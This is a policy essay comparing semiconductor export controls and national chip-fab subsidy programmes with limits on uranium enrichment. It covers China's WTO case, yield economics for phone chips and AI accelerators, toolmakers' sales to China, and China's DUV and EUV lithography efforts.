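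How the newer countries on this list got their technology also supports the view that controls on sales have worked. Germany was a partner in Urenco. Japan, India, Brazil and Argentina largely developed their own working plants, while Pakistan, Iran and North Korea relied on theft or smuggling. No supplier government appears to have openly sold an enrichment plant to a new non-nuclear-weapon state since West Germany's deal with Brazil. By this measure, civilian demand has weakened limits on enrichment very little, and the worst failures came from a black market.

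But suppliers were only partly responsible for limiting the spread of enrichment. Forecasters in the early 1970s expected the world to have thousands of gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had about 350. As a result, far fewer countries than expected had a fuel supply to protect. Those that had one could usually buy enriched uranium for less than it would cost to make. Centrifuges are also hard to build, and many of the countries able to build them were American allies reluctant to quarrel with Washington. Even competition among suppliers has sometimes helped, because companies that sell fuel do not want their customers to make their own.

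The weakening of limits on enrichment is easier to see in the conditions that the United States sets. It asked the Emirates to renounce enrichment in 2009, offered South Korea a conditional route to it in 2015, and in 2026 offered Saudi Arabia a route that did not require the Additional Protocol. Such changes take a long time to affect the number of enrichment plants. For example, Brazil's navy began centrifuge work in the late 1970s, but the plant at Resende did not open until 2006.

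## On what grounds do states claim their own leading-edge chip plants?

No treaty forbids a state to make advanced chips, entitles it to the machines for making them, or requires it to let inspectors into its fabs. A government that builds a leading-edge fab relies on the general freedom of states to run their own economies. Iran relies on the same freedom to enrich uranium, but it accepted conditions when it joined the NPT, and no chipmaking state has accepted similar conditions on its fabs.

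Governments therefore defend their fabs on other grounds, arguing that a country unable to make essential chips is not fully sovereign, that chipmaking leads to a richer economy, that suppliers should not discriminate between customers, and that imports can stop without warning. Only the complaint about discrimination can be brought to a legal forum, the World Trade Organization (WTO), where China filed one in 2022.

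### China's case at the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods between the WTO's 166 members. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to similar goods bound for every other member. Article XI bans restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, and names export licences among the measures it covers. A WTO member that blocks exports must therefore find an exception that covers the restriction. This gives a buyer refused goods a more definite claim than the NPT does, since the NPT requires nuclear suppliers only to "facilitate" exchange as far as possible.

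On 12 December 2022, two months after the United States imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China requested consultations with it, the formal first step in a WTO dispute. China alleges that Washington restricts civilian products and commercial companies to keep its technological lead, according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026). It contrasts the 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under international agreements, and objects that American officials presume against granting licences for China but in favour of granting them for some other destinations. China has expanded the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025. In 2023 it also demanded that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan notify the WTO of their agreement on chip controls, according to Space Daily's *China calls for WTO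 review of US led chip export restrictions*.

The United States agreed to talk but denied that the WTO could judge the matter. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues (TechNode, *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions*, 2022). When the American ambassador, María Pagán, let Taiwan join the consultations, she also wrote that security issues are "not susceptible to review" (Pagán, 2023).

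The American defence rests on GATT's Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also come under one of three headings: fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, and the materials they come from; trade in arms, and in other goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly"; and action taken in "war or other emergency in international relations". A government that refuses to sell enriched uranium can therefore rely on the first heading, but one that refuses to sell chips has to show that they supply a military or that there is an emergency.

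Members disagree about who decides whether a heading applies. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing and warned that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". That is still the main objection to controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, without examining whether the licences were discriminatory. Governments rarely invoked the exception for decades afterwards. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* attributes its more frequent use after 2017 largely to the first Trump administration, which used it to defend tariffs.

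A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in 2019, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia argued, with American support, that each state judges its own security. The panel reasoned that the headings limit a state's discretion and would be pointless if the state alone decided whether they applied, so a panel must check for itself whether there is an emergency (WTO, 2019). The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, or a comparable crisis, and held that "political or economic differences" are not enough. A state acting in good faith still has most of the say over what its security requires. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

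Later panels took the same approach but were stricter with the states before them. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's rift with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between Saudi security and a refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari programmes. In December 2022 the United States lost disputes over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". In the Hong Kong case the panel noted that nobody had broken off diplomatic or economic relations. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement, WT/DS597/R*, doubt that the United States could have met such a high threshold even with better evidence.

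A panel on chips would probably first consider whether the controls breach Articles I and XI. Jaffe considers even that a close call, mainly because states have rarely litigated export controls. The panel would then turn to the exception. The United States would struggle to show an emergency in its relations with China, since the two countries trade and negotiate every week. It would have a better case under the provision on military supply. Jaffe cites legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda's proposed test, which is based on how likely the goods are to reach an army, how sensitive they are, and whether military tension exists. Jaffe thinks press reports that Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips would help the American case.

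That evidence supports controls on AI accelerators better than controls on machines for a fab that mostly makes phone chips. The 2019 panel also thought this heading required a "close and genuine relationship" between a measure and its aim. Chinese lawyers could cite Gina Raimondo's remark about not letting China catch up as evidence of a different aim. No panel has yet applied the military-supply heading, so predictions about it are guesses.

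China may never get a ruling. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* explains that members must allow 60 days for consultations before asking for a panel, but China still had not asked for one when Jaffe published in April 2026. Winning would bring China little, because a losing government can stop a ruling by appealing it. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to sit since 2019 because the United States blocks new judges. The United States stopped the steel and Hong Kong rulings this way in January 2023, according to The Vibes' *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs* (2023). China may also be wary of a strict reading, because it restricts its own exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that chipmakers and armies need.

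The United States wants to end such cases altogether. In March 2026, its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed that members adopt an official interpretation of the security exception under which a panel would only record that a government had invoked it. Three-quarters of the members would have to agree, which is unlikely. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in 2024 but stressed that an injured country could still seek "rebalancing" for lost trade, even if the measure was lawful. A trade-law blog post, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), asks whether the Trump administration still accepts this, because China would have no remedy if it doesn't.

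For now the case is mostly a formal record of a complaint that Chinese officials make elsewhere. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson called on Washington to drop its "discriminatory measures" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). After the November rule on data centres, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of overstretching national security (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026).

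### What governments are paying for

| Programme | Money | Processes sought | Main intended customers | Built or begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, since 2014 | 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion) in three national funds, plus local aid | Every generation, including the newest | Chinese phone, computer, car and AI companies | Many mature fabs; advanced chips made with DUV |
| US CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39 billion for manufacturing, plus tax credits | Newest and mature | American chip designers, carmakers and defence firms | TSMC in Arizona at 4 nm since late 2024; Intel's newest process there since 2025 |
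| European Chips Act, 2023 | Over €52 billion, public and private, committed to production | Newest and mature | Carmakers, industry and telecoms | Mainly mature fabs; a TSMC-led plant in Dresden due to open in 2027 |
| Proposed EU Chips Act 2.0, 2026 | Investment goal of €120 billion by 2035 | 3 nm or finer | AI data centres, industry and defence | Pilot production envisaged for 2030–2033 |
| Japan's Rapidus, founded 2022 | About ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion) of planned state support | 2 nm, then 1.4 nm | Designers of AI and high-performance chips | Pilot line and a working 2 nm prototype |
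| India Semiconductor Mission, 2021 | 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion) | Mostly 28 nm and older so far | Makers of cars, appliances and electronics | Assembly plants; construction of the first large commercial fab began in 2024 |

The sums are not strictly comparable, because some include private investment and others leave out tax relief or local subsidies. But they do show that several governments besides China pay companies to make chips at home.

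None of these governments presents its fabs as purely civilian. In its 2014 guideline, the Chinese government called chips strategic for both economic development and national security. The US Congress passed the CHIPS Act for much the same reasons. When India's government announced its mission in December 2021, it wanted "trusted sources" of chips for critical infrastructure. Iran, by contrast, has to deny any military purpose for its uranium enrichment, because the NPT protects only peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A state that wants a fab can openly give a security reason, which may even help it win money from its legislature.

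China set the most ambitious targets. According to Lee, its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 was meant to move the country from cheap goods into high-tech industries. The accompanying roadmap set a target for China to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the share at about 17 per cent in 2021, and foreign-owned plants in China made more than half of that.

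American officials wanted to bring back manufacturing that had moved to Asia. Raimondo said in 2024 that the country made none of the world's leading-edge logic chips and should make about a fifth of them by 2030. Most of the progress so far has come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose Arizona fabs supply Apple, Nvidia and AMD. In 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the only American company trying to make such chips both for itself and for others.

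European officials speak most directly of sovereignty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes technological sovereignty as keeping Europe able "to choose its own path". It puts the EU's share of world chip production at less than 10 per cent but, according to a footnote, this figure counts only the revenues of companies with headquarters in the EU. TSMC's share of the Dresden plant would therefore add nothing to it, and neither does the fab in Ireland where Intel has used EUV machines since 2023. Both plants would keep running if ships could not leave Taiwan, but TSMC and Intel would still have to answer to foreign governments. Whether such plants count as "European" depends on whether Europe wants protection from interrupted shipments or from foreign control.

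The proposal's main project is a fab for AI chips. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes a €30 billion plant using a 3-nanometre process, while van Gerven's *EU doesn't give up on leading-edge manufacturing ambitions* (2026) refers to a fab below 2 nanometres. Either would be a big step for a region that now depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips finer than 5 nanometres.

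Japan is taking the largest technical risk. Rapidus licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM and sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. ASML delivered an EUV machine to Rapidus's plant in Hokkaido in December 2024. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, had a working prototype transistor that July, and aims for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027. It has not published its yield. The Japanese government is the largest shareholder and holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions, including technology partnerships.

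India has been more modest. Since 2022 it has offered to pay half the cost of a fab on any process, and its first big project, by the Tata group and the Taiwanese company PSMC, will start with 28-nanometre and older chips. The subsidy is meant to get India into the industry, and its leaders talk about leading-edge production as a later stage.

### Could domestic customers keep a fab busy?

Outsiders test a fuel claim by counting reactors. For a fab, they can ask whether the country's own companies could use what it makes.

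Rapidus plans to reach about 25,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for roughly 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. If 80 per cent of them work, the fab could make about 150 million processors a year, five times the roughly 30 million phones that Japanese consumers buy. Most of those phones are iPhones, and Apple buys their processors from TSMC. So although many people in Japan use advanced chips, few companies there order them.

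The chief executive of Rapidus said in early 2026 that it was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding; 60 Clients in Talks* (2026). By mid-2026 Tom's Hardware could find no customer committed to a large order. The lack of large orders matters more than whether the prototype works, because a half-empty fab has nearly the same costs as a full one. TSMC has sold a 2-nanometre process since late 2025, and chip designers need a good reason to choose a newcomer two years behind it.

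Europe has a similar problem. Its carmakers and industrial firms buy many chips, but mostly older kinds. The European Commission therefore wants to build AI data centres and steer public purchasing to give European fabs buyers. Governments have created markets before, but this is like ordering reactors to create demand for a planned enrichment plant's fuel.

The United States easily passes the test, because its companies design most of the world's leading-edge chips and provide most of TSMC's revenue. China also passes. The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2024), reported that China produced around a third of the world's electronics and accounted for 29 per cent of chip sales in 2023. Some of that demand comes from foreign brands that assemble their products in China but choose the chips elsewhere. Chinese makers of phones, cars and servers could still fill several leading-edge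 fabs, so demand gives China a much stronger case for its own fabs than it has ever given Iran for enrichment.

Demand of this size does not show what else a fab is for. The same 300-millimetre wafer holds about 65 AI accelerators of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. If 60 per cent work, 2,600 wafers would supply a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. That is about three days' intake for a fab of Rapidus's planned size, although the wafers would take months to process and the accelerators would also need memory and packaging. Whether or not its owner wants it, a large civilian chip business provides a large strategic option, as a large enrichment plant does.

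### Is it cheaper to buy?

Making chips domestically usually costs more. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and SIA estimated that building and running a new fab for ten years cost about 30 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Government incentives accounted for a large part of the gap. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost her company between 5 and 20 per cent more than chips from Taiwan. A company could reasonably pay that much more as insurance against a war or an earthquake.

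The premium is much larger for a country that wants to make chips without the best equipment or an experienced partner. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable processes. Rapidus has said that its chips could cost about ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream ones, but that compares new chips with old ones. Customers will want to know how its price compares with TSMC's for the same process, which nobody can say until Rapidus is making chips in volume.

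Complete self-sufficiency would cost far more than a few fabs. The same consulting group and SIA calculated in 2021 that building a separate supply chain in every region would require at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. SIA represents companies that trade across borders and also wanted subsidies at home, so it had an interest in presenting full self-sufficiency as far more expensive than a few domestic fabs. Still, a fab needs machines, chemicals and design software from many countries, so a government that pays only for the fab shifts its dependence from foreign fabs to the foreign suppliers of those inputs.

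Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), found that chipmakers improve with experience, but less than people often assume, and that much of the benefit reaches other countries. This weakens the case for subsidising fabs to make a country richer, but it matters less to a government that mainly wants chips in a crisis.

The first Chips Act aimed to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged this very unlikely, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7 per cent. It added that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the expected funding and so could do little to steer the rest. A few months later Intel dropped its planned €30 billion fab at Magdeburg in Germany. Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, replied that other countries had also invested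 heavily and that Europe had at least kept its share of a market that doubled, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*. This is a fair defence of the spending but not of the target, since anybody setting it in 2022 could see that America and Asia were spending too.

Japan's bill could also grow. Tom's Hardware reports that reaching stable 2-nanometre production will cost about ¥5 trillion. The Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* puts the state's promised support at up to ¥2.45 trillion by April 2026, and the state has added more since. Rapidus is also seeking about ¥1 trillion in private equity and more than ¥2 trillion in other private finance, according to Argus Media. But private investors put in ¥167.6 billion in the February 2026 round, so the government may have to choose between paying much more and losing what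 it has spent.

### What ran short in 2021?

Officials often defend new fabs by citing the 2021 chip shortage. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and chipmakers had sold the capacity to makers of computers and phones. When car sales recovered, carmakers could not get enough chips. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the industry built 7.7 million fewer cars that year as a result.

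Most of the chips in short supply were old designs. When the US Commerce Department surveyed about 150 companies, it found the worst shortages in microcontrollers and analogue chips made on processes of 40 nanometres and above, in some cases far above. Buyers' typical stocks of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five. Larger stocks and more fabs for these older processes would have helped, but a 2-nanometre fab would not, because carmakers would have had to redesign their parts for much more expensive chips.

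Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap components for cars. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant because the Dutch government had taken control of the company. Several carmakers cut production or warned that they would have to. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China for packaging, so its European fabs did not protect its customers.

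These episodes support the case for the mature-chip half of the national programmes. TSMC's first fab at Kumamoto in southern Japan, whose backers include Sony, Denso and Toyota, has made 12- to 28-nanometre chips for cars and industry since December 2024. The Dresden and Tata fabs serve similar needs. Governments need a different argument for leading-edge plants, and they usually argue that TSMC makes around nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan, which China claims. This dependence is a serious risk for the future, but the 2021 shortage is not evidence of it.

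### Do export controls prove the need for independence?

Chinese officials answer complaints about cost by saying that import prices are irrelevant when the seller is not allowed to sell. Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best AI accelerators freely since 2022, and they have never been able to buy an EUV machine. For those products, domestic production only has to be better than going without, even if TSMC's prices are lower.

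The argument is sound for China today, but it does not explain how the programme began. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before Huawei went on the Entity List, so American officials can say that the controls were a response to China's plans. Chinese planners had some grounds for worry even then, since the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015. In 2018 it briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers and almost put it out of business. Each side can now cite the other's last move as justification, and the controls have given Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic chips they would once have turned down.

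American allies have also faced export controls or the prospect of them. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Jaffe cites research showing that the controls drastically reduced trade in these chemicals between the two countries. South Korea complained to the WTO and dropped the case in 2023. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited sales of accelerators to India and to several EU members, including Poland and Portugal. European officials who want a home supply of AI chips can therefore cite an actual American plan to limit sales to EU countries.

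For allies, however, this is a stronger reason to have several suppliers than to have a national one. South Korea responded to the Japanese controls partly by buying elsewhere. A country that can still order from TSMC, Samsung and Intel gains less security from an expensive domestic fab than China does.

### Whose fabs meet objections?

Rapidus and SMIC are both state-funded national champions that want to make leading-edge chips for phones and AI. The US government did not publicly object when ASML shipped an EUV machine to Rapidus, but it lobbied to stop a sale when the reported buyer was SMIC. An American company also taught Rapidus's engineers the manufacturing process. The US government gave TSMC $6.6 billion to build in Arizona.

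American objections to China's chip industry go beyond military use. The US Trade Representative found that China had pursued dominance in chips through "increasingly aggressive and sweeping non-market policies", according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). A new tariff on Chinese chips, now set at zero, will rise in June 2027 to a rate the government has yet to announce. The investigation concentrated on mature chips, so the United States opposes Chinese fabs that make them on trade grounds and leading-edge fabs on security grounds.

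The trade complaint against China has substance. SIA (2025) describes central, provincial and local support for Chinese chipmakers, and rules that favour domestic chips and shut out foreign ones. But Western governments are moving in a similar direction. China complained at the WTO in 2023 that the CHIPS Act contained discriminatory subsidies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US Semiconductor Law as "Supply Chain Disruption" at WTO Regular*. Companies that take CHIPS Act money must also agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. The EU now proposes to let public buyers weigh security of supply as well as price, which would favour European chips in some contracts. China's support is larger and its rules are stricter, but a government that subsidises its own fabs cannot easily object to subsidies as such.

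When Iran complains that other states may enrich uranium, nuclear suppliers can point to its breach of safeguards. They also have written criteria, though they sometimes bend them for friends, so a state they refuse can see what it would have to do. Chip suppliers can't give China a similar answer, because China has broken no agreement by making chips and no inspection would entitle it to an EUV machine. The United States objects to who China is and what its army might do, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can't change either.

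Chip controls are also milder than the measures taken against enrichment. The Security Council has ordered Iran to stop enriching, and two countries have bombed its plants. Nobody has ordered China to stop making chips or attacked its fabs. Suppliers have only refused to help, which leaves China free to build whatever it can with its own tools and those it has already bought.

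## How does consumer demand weaken the chokepoints in chipmaking?

Export controls keep certain machines and chips out of China, but they do not take away Chinese chipmakers' customers. Phone and computer sales help pay for new manufacturing processes, and they give fabs enough volume to find and fix their mistakes. These sales also make China one of the largest markets for chipmaking equipment, so foreign toolmakers lose a lot of money when governments tell them not to sell there. When they stop selling, Chinese toolmakers gain customers who might otherwise never have tried their machines.

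### Phone buyers help pay for new processes

A chipmaker spends billions of dollars on a new process before it sells any wafers, so it wants a first customer that will order one chip in very large numbers and pay extra for it. Phone companies suit it well because they launch new models every year and their customers notice longer battery life.

TSMC's new processes have usually been used for phones first and AI accelerators two or three years later. Apple and Huawei used its 7-nanometre process for phones in 2018, and Nvidia used it for a data-centre AI chip in 2020. A 5-nanometre process reached phones in 2020 and Nvidia's H100 accelerator in 2022. Apple has sold phones with 3-nanometre chips since 2023, and Nvidia's first 3-nanometre accelerators, called Rubin, date from 2026. Phone buyers had therefore helped pay for each process's difficult early years before AI companies needed it.

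TSMC depends less on phones than it used to. They brought in about half of its revenue in 2019 but only about 35 per cent in 2024, when data-centre and other high-performance chips passed 50 per cent. AI customers can now pay for a new manufacturing process themselves.

SMIC still depends on consumers, earning about four-fifths of its 2024 wafer revenue from chips for phones, computers and other consumer electronics. It made most of these chips on older processes. Huawei, its main customer for advanced chips, returned to the top of the phone market with processors made in China, and its consumer revenue rose from about 214 billion yuan in 2022 to 339 billion in 2024. The Chinese state also paid for much of SMIC's progress, so outsiders can't say how much of it phone buyers financed.

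### Why do phone chips come before AI accelerators?

Phone chips are small, so they are much easier to produce on a process that still has many defects. The usual estimate of how many chips fit on a wafer is N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge.

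For a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 643 − 64, or 579 chips, if each is a phone processor of 110 square millimetres. For an accelerator of 814 square millimetres, the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100, it gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole chips.

Some of these chips will not work. If defects land on the wafer at random, the share of chips without any is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If D is 0.2, the average phone chip has 0.22 defects and about 80 per cent of phone chips work. The average accelerator has 1.63 defects, and about 20 per cent of accelerators work.

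| Defects per cm² | Working phone chips per wafer | Working accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 334 (58%) | 1 (2%) |
| 0.2 | 465 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| 0.1 | 519 (90%) | 28 (44%) |

A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre can sustain a phone-chip business but produces almost no accelerators it can sell. Reducing the rate to 0.2 raises its output of phone chips by about 40 per cent and its output of accelerators more than tenfold. Engineers reduce defects largely by processing wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting the machines. They can do this on wafers that phone customers pay for, and accelerator production benefits most. However, Goldberg and colleagues found that experience helps less than people often assume.

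Suppose a fab at 0.2 defects switches 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to accelerators. Each month it would make about 465,000 fewer phone chips and about 12,400 more accelerators, or nearly 150,000 more accelerators a year. A year's accelerators would be enough for a very large AI data centre, and a phone company selling tens of millions of handsets a year could manage without the lost phone chips. At 0.5 defects, the same 1,000 wafers would yield only about 1,100 accelerators a month.

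The formula somewhat overstates how hard it is to make large chips. Designers build in spare circuits, and they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. They can also split a large processor into smaller pieces and join them in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses this as a way for Huawei to offset SMIC's older processes.

### From the Mate 60 to the Ascend

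SMIC first used its 7-nanometre process for a simpler product than a phone chip. In 2022 TechInsights found a chip made with this process in a bitcoin-mining machine. The chip was small and repeated the same circuit many times. In August 2023, three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with the Kirin 9000S, a processor that SMIC had made with DUV machines on its second-generation 7-nanometre process, N+2.

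The chip was better than many Western analysts expected. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared one of the chip's processor cores with the same core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip, which Samsung had made on a nominally more advanced process. The two cores were about equal in performance and power consumption. SemiAnalysis attributed this partly to good yield at SMIC and poor yield at Samsung, though SMIC does not publish its yields.

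Huawei's 2024 flagship used the same process generation. In late 2025, SMIC moved to a denser version, N+3, for the Kirin 9030 series. A teardown described in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) found that density had improved further, but that the chip was significantly less efficient than those of foreign competitors.

On 1 October 2026 Huawei launched the Mate 90 series. The most expensive model has a Kirin 9050 Pro chip, in which Huawei stacks layers of logic instead of shrinking the transistors, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the people who did a teardown confirmed the stacking and found the results impressive. Huawei says that the chip contains no American-made components (Amir (2026),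 in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*), but this claim does not cover the machines in SMIC's fabs.

Huawei calls the stacking method LogicFolding. The research group Epoch AI expects it to reach Huawei's Ascend accelerators only in 2030, four years after the phone. So Huawei, like TSMC's customers, is trying a difficult manufacturing method on phones first.

The accelerators have relied much more on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled. Each 910C joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres. For the Ascend 950, its 2026 successor, Huawei depends much more on SMIC and has shrunk the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield. At 0.2 defects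 per square centimetre, a wafer would give working dies for about ten of the older accelerators or 32 of the newer ones.

This lowered the performance of Huawei's chips. On 8-bit arithmetic, which AI developers use heavily, the 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, and the 950 is about half as fast.

Once yields are tolerable, AI accelerators are more profitable than phone chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950, so 32 of them would sell for $640,000, though Huawei would also have to pay for memory and packaging. To bring in as much, the 465 phone chips from a wafer would have to sell for nearly $1,400 each, about what Huawei charges for a whole Mate 90 Pro Max. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout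 as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Phone sales helped SMIC through the difficult early stage, and sales to ordinary AI companies can now support expansion.

### How much do foreign toolmakers depend on China?

The companies that make chipmaking equipment have earned a large part of their revenue from the country that the controls are meant to restrict. Their accounts show these approximate shares for China:

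| Year | ASML | Applied Materials | Lam Research | KLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 28% | 31% | 29% |
| 2023 | 29% | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| 2024 | 41% | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| 2025 | 33% | 30% | 34% | 33% |

The ASML figures cover only new machines. Including servicing, its total sales to China in 2024 were about €10 billion. The three American companies' figures include servicing and are for financial years that end in June or October. Even so, all four companies became more dependent on China after the United States announced its broad controls in October 2022. Chinese fabs bought whatever they still could before the rules tightened again, and chipmakers elsewhere were spending less.

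A company in this position has good reason to lobby against controls, and its government has reason to listen. ASML employs thousands of people in the Netherlands and pays for its research out of sales. Toolmakers also argue that if one country stops its companies from selling, a foreign competitor will take the order. This objection is serious when only one government enforces the controls, but weak where ASML has no competitor.

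ASML's dependence on China has since fallen, with China accounting for roughly 16 per cent of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The AI boom has increased orders from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and ASML plans to expand its capacity to make immersion DUV machines by 30 per cent in 2027. A toolmaker that can sell its machines elsewhere loses less by turning China away. The boom has therefore made it easier for governments to restrict sales, at least while it lasts, as well as making accelerators more important to them.

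ASML also earns money by maintaining machines it has already sold. The MATCH Act, the American bill that the Dutch trade minister objected to, would restrict servicing and technical help as well as sales of new machines. Chinese fabs would then have to repair their existing machines without ASML. This would hurt them sooner than a ban on new sales, because lithography machines need constant maintenance, and it would give them another reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

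### A guaranteed market for Chinese toolmakers

A fab manager normally avoids untested machines, because one bad step can ruin a wafer that has already been through hundreds of others, and saving money on the machine is rarely worth that risk. This makes it hard for new toolmakers to improve, since they need to test their machines in a working fab to learn what fails. Export controls remove this obstacle, because a fab that cannot buy the foreign machine, or fears that it soon won't be able to, has to help a domestic supplier make a usable one.

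Chinese companies have done best in etching and in deposition, the laying down of thin films. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has taken business from American suppliers in both. The Chinese government also reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so part of the toolmakers' guaranteed market comes from government policy rather than from consumer demand.

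Progress in lithography has been slower. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, citing two people familiar with the work, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin of Reuters, citing one anonymous source, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and has taken in teams from older Chinese lithography companies. Neither Aishengna nor its reported customers replied to questions.

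Most later accounts are based on these two reports. One such account, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), compares Chinese output with ASML's. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, and Chinese output would be about 4 per cent of that. If ASML expands as planned and Aishengna meets its target, the figure for 2027 would be about 12 per cent. The Chinese machines are also slower and less reliable, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

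The first deliveries are due to go to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Legislation before the House of Representatives would cut off all three from ASML, so they have a strong reason to accept a worse machine. SMIC has been testing one since September 2025.

ChinaTechNews.com contrasts the news with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would have immersion DUV on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing do not refute the forecast. Potkin quotes analysts at JP Morgan Chase, who pointed out that a fab needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. The number of machines SMIC uses to make chips for sale, and how many of those chips work, will be a better guide than the number delivered.

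### The EUV prototype

Most of what outsiders know about China's EUV machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies on people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers finished the prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the report was published. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

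ASML completed its own first prototype in 2001 and says commercial chips took nearly two more decades. China may need less time because it knows the method works and can study existing machines. According to Reuters, the team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through companies that hide the final buyer. It also hires retired engineers. Used machines, spare parts and experienced people are easier to get from a commercial industry than from a secret weapons programme. In enrichment, Khan also took his centrifuge designs from a commercial company, Urenco, but its old machines have never appeared at public auctions.

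Optics is the hardest problem, and money and parts have not solved it. EUV light doesn't pass through ordinary lenses, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors. The German company Zeiss takes months to make ASML's mirrors, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to produce anything comparable.

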